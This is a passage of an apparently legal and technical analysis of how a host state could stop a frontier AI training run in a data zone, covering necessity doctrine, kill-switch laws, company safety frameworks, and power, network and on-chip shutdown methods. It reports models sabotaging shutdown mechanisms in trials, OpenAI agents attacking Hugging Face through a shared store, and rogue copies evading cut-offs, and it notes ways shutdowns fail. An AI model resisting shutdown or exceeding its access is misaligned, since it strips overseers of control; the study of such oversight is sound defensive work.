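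The ICJ accepted that police may briefly arrest a diplomat caught committing an offence in order to prevent that crime, but it did not extend this exception to entering a building. Herdegen (1986), in *The Abuse of Diplomatic Privileges and Countermeasures*, considers whether necessity, self-defence or the protection of human life could each justify a wider exception, and whether a mission can forfeit its status. Denza's account does not allow forced entry on any of these grounds. Their disagreement is about embassies, though, and an exception should be easier to justify for a commercial building protected only by a hosting treaty.

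### Necessity and an uncertain danger

Necessity is the host's most promising defence because it does not require any wrongdoing by the guest. Article 25 allows a state to invoke it only if:

- the act is the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril;
- the act does not seriously impair an essential interest of the state that is owed the obligation, or of the international community;
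- the obligation does not itself exclude the plea, expressly or by implication;
- the state invoking it has not contributed to the situation.

The International Law Commission discusses several precedents on necessity. In 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and began spilling oil. After other remedies had failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. It gave no legal justification but stressed the extreme danger, and no state protested. Hungary later pleaded necessity for abandoning its part of a Danube dam project agreed with Czechoslovakia. The ICJ accepted necessity as part of customary law but rejected Hungary's plea. It was not convinced that Hungary had no other course, and found that Hungary had helped to bring the situation about. The arbitrators in the Rainbow Warrior case, between France and New Zealand, had earlier doubted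 whether the defence existed.

The essential interest can be the host's own or the international community's, so H could in principle act to protect victims abroad, as in an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

**Grave and imminent peril.** The peril is easy to show if agents in the hub are breaking into hospital systems, but much harder to show with an unfinished model. The commission requires the peril to be "objectively established", so a government's fear is not enough. On the strict reading, a distant danger counts as imminent only if it is certain and inevitable, as the ICJ put it in the Danube case, and hardly anyone could prove that about a model still in training.

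A more flexible reading relies on the commission's remarks about the environment and the safety of large structures, where informed experts often disagree. Some uncertainty about the future does not defeat the plea if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. Under this reading, H might succeed if tests showed that a recent checkpoint could already carry out serious attacks and that the company was about to release it. General concern about frontier models would not be enough. The flexible reading suits AI better, because a state that waited for certainty might not be able to act until the model was in use.

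H would have to judge the danger first, since no court is likely to rule within the few hours when a halt is most useful. But a court or tribunal with jurisdiction could later reject the plea and hold H responsible for the breach. H would therefore need better evidence than its own meters provide, such as a warning from the company's engineers or G's regulator. If G's government asked H to stop the run, H would have consent and would not need to plead necessity.

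**The only way.** The plea fails if H has any other lawful means, even a more expensive or less convenient one. H would have to ask the company and G to stop the run, unless there was no time or they had already refused. If G's regulator was ready to order a halt that the company would obey within the hour, H would find it very hard to defend a police raid.

The effect on the guest's interests depends on what the hub does. A pause in a company's training run costs money but would rarely impair an essential interest of G. Shutting down a private hub that runs G's tax system and population register, however, could do G more harm than the danger H wanted to avert.

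G might also argue that H contributed to the emergency by inviting the cluster and supplying its power. The commission excludes the plea only if the state's contribution was substantial rather than incidental. Ordinary hosting probably would not meet that test, but ignoring repeated warnings about the company might.

Even a successful plea only suspends the obligation. Once the peril has passed, H must comply with the treaty again, which could mean restoring access and power. Article 27 also leaves open whether H owes compensation for material loss, so H might have acted lawfully and still have to pay. The sum could be large for an idle 500-megawatt cluster.

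### Cutting the power from outside

The diplomatic convention forbids entry and search but does not mention electricity. Cutting an embassy's power would more naturally fall under Article 25, which requires the host to provide "full facilities" for the mission's work. Cutting its network connection could also breach Article 27, which protects official communications. In the Tehran case the ICJ found breaches of both articles as well as of inviolability, which supports treating the three as separate obligations.

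On this view, cutting the power is a lesser act than sending in the police, which matters for countermeasures. The International Law Commission accepts that a state may restrict diplomatic privileges as a countermeasure if it respects the inviolability of people, premises and archives. So even if a zone had an embassy's protection, H might be able to suspend its electricity in response to a breach by G, though it could not send in the police.

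The opposing view is that inviolability does more than bar entry. Article 22 also obliges the host to protect a mission from damage and from any disturbance of its peace. On this view, a government that cuts the power to force a result inside the building achieves indirectly what it may not achieve by entering. Cutting the power to an embassy could also endanger the people who live and work there, and the commission does not allow countermeasures to compromise their physical safety.

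For a data zone, the first view is more convincing. Officials outside the fence see no data and take nothing away, and H can restore the supply later. Cutting the supply is still a breach if H promised electricity in the hosting treaty. H would then need a separate defence, but it could more easily show that a temporary cut was proportionate.

Forced entry is also harder to justify if H could stop the run by cutting power at a substation. Necessity covers only what is strictly required, and entry would then not be the only way to stop the run. The police would have a better case for going in if H had tried this and failed, for instance because the hub had switched to its own generators.

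## National laws and company rules: who may order an AI system stopped

International law may excuse a state that stops a training run, but only national law can give an official the authority to order the halt. In the invented case, if a regulator in G telephoned the company and asked it to stop, the company could lawfully refuse unless a statute backed the request. Few states have such a statute for AI, and the existing ones deal mostly with systems already in use.

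### Seven binding stops in forty instruments

Besides coding incidents of harm, Perez surveyed forty instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI. They include laws and executive measures from the United States, the EU, China, Korea and Vietnam, as well as international agreements, technical standards and companies' own safety policies. Perez noted whether each one lets a public authority order a halt, makes a private party carry one out, or requires developers to build in the capacity to halt. The survey also records whether the halt would apply to a running system, a service, a product's availability on the market, or the development of a model.

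Seven of the forty contain a binding requirement of any of these kinds: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules (on generative and on human-like AI services), Korea's two framework acts and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law can be used to stop a running system. The other four apply to a service or to someone's use of it. California's act, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered a system so it can no longer mark its output as AI-made.

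The proportion depends on some counting choices. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots that closely resemble one another, and counting them as one entry would make the result seven in 28. However, Perez includes Korea's newer act only because an order to end a breach of its safety duties might force a company to withdraw a system. The survey also counts enacted laws that had not yet taken effect.

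According to Perez, no instrument in force covers the servers, the chips or the power supply, which are the parts of a data zone that stand on the host's soil. But the survey leaves out laws that regulate older activities where AI is now used, and it would also exclude a state's electricity, policing and fire-safety laws. Officials in H would probably look to those laws first. So no AI law directs an official to cut the power, but some other law may well allow it. The survey also includes no instrument from a Gulf state, so for a Saudi hub it mainly shows what powers a guest state might bring with it.

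If the guest state were the United States, it would bring very little legal power to stop an AI system. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but neither law gives the office that receives the report the power to interrupt the model. Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, sets up voluntary government access to frontier models before release and expressly does not create a licensing requirement.

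### What European, Korean and Vietnamese law can stop

The main provisions differ in who decides to stop an AI system and what has to happen first. In the EU act, a "deployer" is the organisation that uses a system, and "high-risk" systems are mostly those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring or policing.

| Provision | Who decides | What stops | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person the deployer assigns to oversee the system | A high-risk system, by a "stop" button or similar means | That person's judgement |
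| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer | Its own use of a high-risk system | Reason to think that even use according to the instructions may present a risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | A general-purpose model's availability on the EU market | The Commission considers the measure necessary |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | The head of any central government agency | The operation of the technology and the services it supplies | Imminent harm to life or body |
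| Vietnam, Law on AI, Article 12 | The competent state agency; developers and providers also have a duty to act | The system, by suspension or recall | A serious incident |

The EU AI Act's stop-button rule, the provision people quote most, requires the provider to build the button and lets the deployer's staff press it, but it doesn't let any public authority order them to. Under Article 26, a deployer suspends only its own use of a system, so the system can keep running for everyone else. National authorities can require a company to withdraw or recall a risky system, and a recall can include disabling it. They may allow up to fifteen working days for this. Companies usually have up to fifteen days to report a serious incident. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI traced the attack to them, in far less than fifteen days.

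None of this covers an unfinished training run, because nobody is yet using the model as a high-risk system. Article 93 is more relevant because it applies to general-purpose models, which include frontier models. A provider that ignores a measure under it risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the article lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the market, and a model in training is not on the market. The Commission could at most warn that the finished model could not be sold in Europe. That might persuade a company with many European customers to stop, though probably not within hours. A model withdrawn from the EU could also keep running in a hub for customers elsewhere.

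Of the enacted laws, Korea's Article 60 best fits a training run. It applies to the technology's developers as well as its users, and it defines an emergency shutdown to include stopping the technology's operation as well as services to outsiders. A Korean official could argue that training a model counts as operating the technology. The condition for ordering a shutdown would be harder to satisfy. Theft of the weights poses no imminent physical threat to anyone, nor do most cyberattacks, and an unfinished model would qualify only if it was already doing something dangerous or was about to.

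The recipient of a Korean request must comply unless it has "good cause" to refuse, a term the article does not define. The recipient need not have a working shutdown mechanism, since the science minister may only recommend one. Perez doubts that the power could meet a real emergency, because it is spread across every central agency and no institution supports it. Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, does little to help, because the minister may order a company to end a breach of its safety duties only after an investigation. The act also funds research into how emergency shutdown might work, although the older act has provided for such shutdowns since 2020.

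Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility more completely than any other national instrument in the survey. When a serious incident occurs, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The state agency may also require a suspension without waiting for the company to fail to act. The law would cover a training run if the model had already caused such an incident, for example by breaking out of its test environment, but not if the run merely seemed likely to produce a dangerous model.

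In Vietnam, the authority may request the suspension of a system that it finds could cause serious harm, even if nothing has happened yet. But this is a transitional rule for systems already operating when the law took effect, and it lasts twelve months, or eighteen in healthcare, education and finance.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would do more than any other bill to fill the gap in American law. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. It would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow, restrict or shut down an AI system. Perez calls it the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a system in operation.

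The bill would cover an AI system only if the computing used to develop it cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It would apply to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates' revenue. These companies would have to keep the ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

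An order requires a "covered incident", which means one of four things:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with it;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

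Only the second requires actual damage, so the government could act early if a system hid something from its monitors or gained unauthorised access to its own weights. A customer's cyberattack might also count, as conduct the developer did not intend, but only once the damage reached the threshold. In every case the secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, must determine that an incident "has occurred", so a credible warning is not enough for an emergency order.

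The company would have to obey the order as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and operating records, notify users as far as it could, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify this, on site if necessary. Preserving the weights would keep a restart possible, and the bill sets no conditions for one.

A company could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The petition would fail automatically if the department did not answer within five days. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Defying an emergency order could bring a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other breaches. The department could impose these penalties only after notice and a chance for a hearing, so to force compliance quickly, the attorney general would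 have to ask a court to act.

The bill never mentions unfinished training runs. It lists "compute allocation" among the things that a company might have to be able to throttle, which could describe training, but only for technology the bill already covers. A new model that nobody outside the company can use and that has earned nothing meets neither of the conditions about customers and revenue. If the department applied the revenue test to each model separately, a model released in March 2027 would not be covered until January 2028, even after its release. The department could close some of these gaps, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year. The bill would more easily cover further training of a model already on sale, since an order to shut the model down could plausibly include that training.

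The same conditions make it doubtful that the bill would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a statement from Ted Lieu's office, says that the bill addresses the problems behind that incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in an internal test with a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and systems not offered to third parties. A government lawyer could argue that the test was no longer controlled once the agents reached the open internet. That would deal with the testing exclusion, but not with the exclusion for systems not offered to third parties, since the model was unreleased.

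In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, the newly elected House Democratic caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, the bill lapses and its sponsors must introduce it again.

### S.B. 1047 and the training run

An earlier Californian bill, S.B. 1047, explicitly covered training. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", defined as stopping the training of the model, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control. In some circumstances the operator of a computing cluster would also have needed a shutdown capability, which would have been useful in a data zone run by a firm other than the developer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

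S.B. 1047 would have required developers to state in advance when they would shut a model down and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, but it would have left the emergency decision to the company. H.R. 9917 gives that decision to an official but does not cover training. A legislature that wanted a public power to halt a training run would have to combine S.B. 1047's coverage of training with the official authority in H.R. 9917.

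### Britain's proposed power over data centres

A British proposal went further than either bill by covering data centres as well as AI systems. In 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and eleven co-sponsors from several parties proposed a clause on "last-resort powers" for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause, published in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would have let ministers make regulations allowing the secretary of state to direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems that it uses or deploys.

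The secretary of state would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of important networks, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The system also had to be available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services. An unreleased model in training could therefore not have triggered the power, but an order to close a data centre because of a deployed model would also have stopped any training there. The regulations also had to impose duties on centres used for training, including having the technical equipment to comply with an order, maintaining a secure channel to the government and holding regular exercises.

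Failing to meet those duties would have been an offence. The regulations could have let officials close the premises or turn the systems off themselves if they reasonably believed that someone was committing the offence or was about to. An operator could then have asked the High Court to cancel the measures or order compensation.

Of all the proposals, this one comes closest to what a host state would need, because it applies to the site and allows physical action there. Its effect in a foreign-jurisdiction data zone would depend on the hosting treaty. If H had such a statute but had agreed that G's law would apply inside the hub, the company could argue that H's shutdown power did not extend into the hub. H would reply that it had not given up its rules on the safety of buildings and networks.

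The British clause does not appear to have become part of the bill. It was before MPs at report stage on 16 June (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026), and the bill then went on to its third reading. In September, members of the House of Lords were still calling for emergency powers such as a kill switch (Kelly, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, 2026). Ministers were considering a power at the time to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks (Howse, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, 2026).

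On 19 October the government proposed a clause of its own. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says it would help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, is much more critical of what seems to be the same clause. In Smith's account, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and impose sanctions if they refused. The law could apply to a foreign developer if a British energy company or data centre relied on its model. Inspection and testing would give officials better evidence for a halt, but neither article mentions a power to order one.

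### Export controls and emergency economic powers

The United States has already brought about a halt without a statute on halting AI. In June 2026 it issued an export-control directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. American export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even if both parties are in the United States, so export rules can restrict who may use a model. According to Perez, the government has neither published the directive nor stated its legal basis, which makes it hard to judge how widely the same method could be applied. Lieu's office calls the directive an awkward use of export law.

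Suppose that G in the invented case is the United States. A similar directive would bar every non-American from the model, including the hub's local staff and the company's own foreign engineers. Training would stop if the cluster could not run without them, but otherwise American engineers could continue it remotely. A directive could also forbid the company to send controlled code or weights to H, and a company running its training there from the United States might then be unable to continue lawfully. Either order would make the company's conduct illegal, but the company itself would still have to end the job.

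Export controls on chips give the United States a different kind of influence. An American-designed chip generally stays subject to American export rules after delivery, so its owner may need permission to resell or move it. But as Perez notes, these controls apply to acquiring chips, not operating them. Refusing further licences would delay the next phase of a cluster and might eventually leave it short of spare parts, but for weeks it would have little effect on a run already under way.

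A licence condition could do more, because the exporting government can set it before the chips leave. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. The department said its approval depended on strict security and reporting requirements. These requirements can help the US government learn who is using the chips and whether they have been diverted, but do not in themselves let an American official stop a job running on them. A later licence could require the buyer to halt a job on request. A buyer that refused could lose future shipments, which should give one that plans to keep expanding some reason to comply.

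The president can also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. It allows a president who declares an emergency over an unusual threat from abroad to forbid Americans to deal with foreign persons and property. An order against the hub's foreign operator could cut it off from American software, maintenance and payments. Such an order would suit a case where the operator was defying the United States or helping an attacker. It fits less well when an American company's own model goes wrong, because the threat must come wholly or largely from outside the country. Even if the operator lost its suppliers, it could leave the machines running.

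### Ordering a company at home and stopping machines abroad

All these powers are strongest against a company with managers, staff and money in the state that gives the order. H.R. 9917 does not specify where a covered system's machines must be located, so G could order the company at home to shut down a model in H. The company might object that American courts presume a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. The government could answer that it was ordering only people in the United States.

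G's position would be weaker if it needed something done at the hub. The bill lets the department investigate outside the United States only "consistent with applicable law", and the on-site inspection that confirms a shutdown would need H's consent. A separate operator would make this harder, because the bill is aimed at companies that run the AI system and offer it to others, and a local firm that only rents out machines might not be covered. If the developer's engineers had lost access and only that firm's technicians could turn off the hardware, G's order would be addressed to a company that could not carry it out.

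A state can also keep a foreign service out. Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, when a service from outside the mainland breaks them, the internet regulator notifies other bodies to take technical and other necessary measures. Blocking the connection protects users in China but does not stop the model from running.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have promised

Where no law applies, a duty to stop can come only from the company's own safety framework, a published policy on what it will do as its models become more dangerous. Perez classifies the frameworks of the three leading American developers as non-binding and finds that none requires the company to build the ability to interrupt a running model.

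OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) comes closest to a promise to stop training. If a model reaches the "Critical" capability threshold, the company commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a matching standard. The framework does not define how much work must stop. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that a model had reached that threshold for cyberattacks, it paused some activities and isolated the model but continued developing it.

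Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, July 2026) describes three situations that differ in what competitors are doing. In two of them, it commits the company to delay development and deployment as needed. An outsider invoking this commitment would therefore have to make a case about Anthropic's competitors as well as its model. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.1, April 2026) provides for withholding a model from outside users while the remaining risk is unacceptable. That judgement comes after training and before release. Neither document provides for stopping a model already in use.

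In each case the company decides whether its own threshold has been crossed, and neither G nor H can enforce the promise just because it is public. A state could change this by making the framework a condition of a licence or a hosting agreement. The condition would have to bind the hub's operator too, because a developer's policy does not bind the firm that owns the machines.

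## The engineering: what cutting power, network or chips does

An order to stop a training run takes effect only when somebody ends a process, opens a circuit breaker, disconnects a cable or withholds something the chips need. Each action leaves something different running.

Barnett and colleagues devote an appendix to emergency shutdown. One task they list is finding which machines a rogue system is running on, for example by tracing its IP address. In a data zone, the host already knows where the building is. Once copies have spread to personal computers, the remaining options are crude: shutting down parts of the electrical grid, using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area, and using cyber weapons. The appendix lists these only as subjects for further research.

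Perez identifies six places where someone can interrupt an AI agent. Perez lists the model separately from the program that carries out its requests because the two usually run on different firms' servers.

| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The company that provides the model | Instructions already issued, which may still take effect |
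| The interfaces to tools and services | The organisation using the agent | A program that may retry or find another route |
| The server running the agent's program | That organisation or its cloud operator | The chance to start the program again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The company that provides the model | A program still running, with requests already sent |
| The computing hardware | The chip maker or a regulator | Chips already delivered, since export controls cover buying them and not running them |
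| The power supply | The electricity utility or the data centre | Effects outside the building, and perhaps damaged logs |

The attack on Hugging Face revealed a seventh site, a shared store of software components. OpenAI's agents were supposed to read the store but not change it. They had coordinated through it, and closing it would have cut them off from one another. Perez's list also has no separate entry for the cables out of the building, although in a data zone the host may control very little besides those cables.

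A training run is simpler to interrupt than an agent because it has no customers and might not use any outside tools. The most important places to interrupt it are the servers, the chips and the power supply.

### Ending the job in software

The quickest and cleanest way to halt a run is for the company's engineers to use the scheduler, the program that assigns work to the machines. One command can end the job on every chip within seconds, or within minutes if the engineers save a checkpoint first, while leaving the logs intact and the cooling running. Another command can restart the job, so the engineers would also have to switch off automatic restarts and lock the accounts that could resubmit it.

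If the operator is a separate firm, it can suspend the developer's account or take back the chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews twenty ways to monitor or control AI hardware and rates this one as deployable now, since cloud companies already use it routinely. However, the customer can take the work to another provider. The method is also unavailable where the developer owns the machines. If one company runs an extended hub for its own use, the host has no separate operator to ask for a suspension.

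A software stop may be less dependable when the model itself resists it. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran over 100,000 trials on thirteen models. To finish a task, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Most resisted more often when the researchers moved that instruction into the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. The test situations were artificial, and in another team's more realistic scenarios, models resisted shutdown about 16 per cent of the time.

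The stop command must therefore come from accounts and machines that the model cannot use. This is easy to arrange for a model that only receives training data. It takes more care if the company lets AI agents submit jobs or repair faults on the same cluster, because those agents need some of the permissions that engineers would use to stop them.

Officials outside the building can partly check whether the company has complied. A cluster drawing 500 megawatts will draw far less once the job ends, and the utility's meter will show the drop. But Ansari points out that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published an error rate for the method. Classifiers that also use network traffic and chip activity have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, though nobody was trying to fool them. Meter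 readings are therefore good evidence that a large run has stopped, but they cannot reliably show that a small deployed model has been shut down.

### From the substation to the chips

Electricity reaches a large data centre at high voltage through a substation, and transformers reduce the voltage on the way to the racks. If the grid supply fails, batteries take over at once and usually last a few minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start. Some sites also have their own power stations, most often gas turbines.

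The utility or grid operator controls the breakers outside the fence, and the company controls everything inside it. If the company agrees to stop, it can open its own breakers and keep its generators off. If it refuses, the host can open only the outside breakers, and the effect depends on the equipment inside.

A data centre that serves customers generally has enough backup generators for its whole load, because it loses business every minute it is offline. A cluster used only for training has less reason to pay for them, since a short outage destroys very little work. Its operator may choose to back up only the cooling pumps, storage and network, and let the chips lose power. Some companies generate their own power because the grid cannot connect them soon enough. For example, xAI started its Memphis cluster in 2024 partly on gas turbines.

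Fuel limits how long a cluster can run on diesel. A generator burns roughly 0.25 litres for each kilowatt-hour, so for the cluster in the invented case to run at full power for two days it would need

500,000 kW × 48 h × 0.25 litres per kWh = 6 million litres.

At 35,000 litres a load, that much fuel would fill about 170 road tankers, and the site would need well over a hundred large generators to burn it. If the site stored less, it would need three or four deliveries an hour, and a government that had just cut the power could also stop lorries at the gate. Cutting power at the substation would therefore probably end a full-scale run on a grid-dependent cluster within minutes, or within a day or two if the company had invested heavily in backup.

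By the same calculation, cutting grid power is much less effective against a deployed model, which needs far fewer chips than a training run. If the company kept just 5 megawatts of machines running to serve one, two days' fuel would be 60,000 litres, less than two tanker loads, and a million-litre tank would last more than a month. The host's electricity meter would read zero during that time, even though the model was still running.

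If a site has its own gas plant, cutting power at the substation would have little effect. The host would have to close the valve on the gas pipeline instead, and the plant could still run for a while on gas already in the pipe. The Saudi draft pledges resources to private hubs, and those resources could include gas as well as electricity. A host that wants to rely on its control of power therefore needs to know, before it approves a hub, how long the site can run by itself and at what load.

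### What a sudden cut does to everyone else

Suddenly losing half a gigawatt of demand is enough to disturb a grid. All the large generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step, and the grid's frequency, which is 60 hertz (cycles per second) in Saudi Arabia, reflects their speed. When a large user suddenly stops drawing power, the generators are producing more than is being used, so they speed up until their controls reduce output.

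For the first moments the rate of change is

ΔP × f ÷ (2 × H × S).

ΔP is the lost load, f the normal frequency and S the combined rating of the generators. H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply that full rating. If 1 gigawatt disappears from a 60-hertz grid rated at 60 gigavolt-amperes (for this purpose, roughly gigawatts) with an inertia constant of 4 seconds, the result is

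1 × 60 ÷ (2 × 4 × 60) = 0.125 hertz per second.

The 500-megawatt cluster would cause half of that. A grid of this size should cope, since operators already plan for a large power station failing without warning, which lowers the frequency rather than raising it. But on a grid of 10 gigavolt-amperes, losing 1 gigawatt of demand would move the frequency by 0.75 hertz per second, fast enough for protective equipment to start disconnecting generators. That could spread the failure to homes and hospitals. Solar panels contribute no spinning mass, so the same cut would change the frequency faster on a sunny afternoon when they supply much of the power.

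A host can avoid most of this by calling the grid's control room first. The controllers can then lower power stations' output over several minutes while the cluster's load comes down in steps. Few AI emergencies would get much worse in those minutes. The exceptions are an attack or theft already under way, which cutting the network deals with faster.

### Grid operators' rules for large users

Grid operators already have some authority to disconnect data centres, for reasons unrelated to AI. Texas made that authority explicit in Senate Bill 6, which the governor signed in June 2025. According to Utility Dive, data centres and other large, non-critical users on the main Texas grid must accept curtailment during "firm load shed", an emergency in which the operator has to cut off customers to save the system. The law also sets up a voluntary scheme in which users of 75 megawatts or more could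 reduce their load or switch to backup generators when asked.

The compulsory part is popularly called a "kill switch". Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* reports that the grid operator can disconnect these users remotely when the grid is under extreme stress. The same equipment could be used in an AI emergency, because a breaker at the edge of the site that responds to a control room will work whatever the reason for opening it.

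The legal authority to cut power is much narrower than the technical ability to do so. It depends on the state of the grid, so a dangerous model would not trigger it when there was plenty of spare power. A committee version of the bill from the Texas Legislature also let the operator direct a large user to "either deploy" its own backup generation "or curtail load". A training cluster with enough generators could comply without interrupting its computing. The passage did not authorise anyone to exceed emissions limits, so air-pollution rules might restrict how long diesel generators could run.

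Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates run their grids under their own codes. Grid codes normally let the operator cut off some customers to keep the system stable, and a hub would be an obvious candidate because it uses as much power as a town. Either code is unlikely to let the operator disconnect a customer because of what its computers are calculating. A Gulf government would probably have to order that cut under emergency or national security powers and have the grid operator carry it out.

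### Why a power cut only delays a run

Suppose the company saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. A cut at a random moment destroys everything since the last save, which is 15 minutes of work on average and 30 at worst. A run of 90 days lasts 129,600 minutes, so the average loss is

15 ÷ 129,600 ≈ 0.01 per cent.

Even if the host cut the power once a day for the whole run, the lost work would total 22.5 hours, or about 1 per cent. The batteries could reduce this loss, because a few minutes of power is often enough to save one more checkpoint before the machines shut down.

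The outage delays the run much more than the lost work does. If the host keeps the power off for a week, the run finishes at least a week late, unless the company moves it. A move requires the checkpoint and a second cluster of similar size that is free at short notice, and few companies keep one idle. A long cut therefore puts real pressure on a developer whose computing is all in one place, and much less on one that can take chips from another project.

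To end the run, someone has to secure every usable copy of the weights. If the treaty lets officials into the hub, they could remove the storage there, but they can't reach a backup in another country. The company might be able to secure all the copies at once if it encrypts its checkpoints and keeps the key in a separate device. Locking that key would make the files unusable without destroying them, so investigators could still study the model later. This method fails if an engineer has kept an unencrypted copy or somebody has already copied the key. Barnett and colleagues rate model weight security as "medium" in readiness, meaning it still needs significant effort to put into practice.

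In the hypothetical case, H can keep the cluster shut down, while G can order the company's managers to lock the key or hand over the copies they control. Either state alone can delay the run, but preventing a restart probably requires both states or the company's cooperation.

Perez notes that an abrupt cut may also destroy or corrupt the logs investigators need to reconstruct what happened. If a model has been attacking outside systems, those logs may be the only record of which systems it reached. That is a good reason to try the software stop first, if the people who control it are cooperating and there is time.

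### Cutting the network

Network links can be the fastest thing to cut. An operator can disable the hub's outside connections at its own routers in seconds, and telecoms companies can do the same from the other end of the cable. The host licenses those companies and can order them to act, subject to any connectivity pledge in the hosting terms. But the host has to find every link. A large site has several fibre routes, and a satellite terminal on the roof would bypass all of them.

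A training run can continue without any of these links because the chips exchange results over a network inside the building and the training data is usually stored locally. If the software restarts failed jobs automatically, the run might continue for days before a fault needed a human decision. However, a run in which the model practises on outside websites or services would lose that part of its training, and a run spread over two distant sites would stall or continue at only one of them.

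Training across distant sites is coming to depend less on fast links. Ansari reports that developers have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, using methods that need little communication between sites. These models are far below the frontier. If the methods reach frontier scale, a single run could be spread across several countries, and cutting off one building would remove some of the run's chips without stopping it.

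A public service in the building, by contrast, stops at once when the network links go down, because its users reach the model over them. If the company sends those users to copies elsewhere, they might notice only a short delay. An agent attacking an outside company from the building also loses its connection, but anything it has already started on other machines continues.

The worst side effect of cutting the network is that the company's own engineers lose control of the run. In the invented case, if H cuts every cable, the engineers in G can no longer see what the model is doing or send the command to end the job, which is the cleanest way to stop it. The run continues, and only people on site can stop it. If the site has no qualified staff at night, there may be nobody who can shut the run down cleanly.

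The order of actions should therefore depend on the emergency. During a theft of the weights or an attack on outsiders, the host should cut the network links first, even if the machines keep computing for an hour. If a dangerous run is not yet reaching outside the building, the engineers should end the job before anyone cuts the network. The host could also block everything except one supervised connection for the remote staff, but somebody would have to set that up beforehand, and an attacker might find the same connection.

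Barnett and colleagues suggest making it harder for rogue copies that left before the cut to gather resources, for instance through identity checks at cloud providers, online financial services and freelance hiring websites. A data zone's host country could impose such checks on its own companies, but many other countries would have to do the same for the measure to work.

### Licences built into the chips

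Some researchers want to build the stop mechanism into the chip. A remote "off" signal is easy to block because, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains, whoever owns the chip controls what information reaches it. The alternative is a chip that stops by default unless it keeps receiving permission, so an owner who blocks messages causes it to halt once its current permission runs out.

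Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block would control some simple function that the chip cannot do without, such as routing data. The procedure has four steps:

1. The block generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, probably through the chip's owner.
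2. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that number with a secret key and sends it back.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Every operation uses up some of the allowance, and at zero the block stops its part of the chip.

Each licence fits only one random number, so an owner can't reuse an old licence. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use up to 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100.

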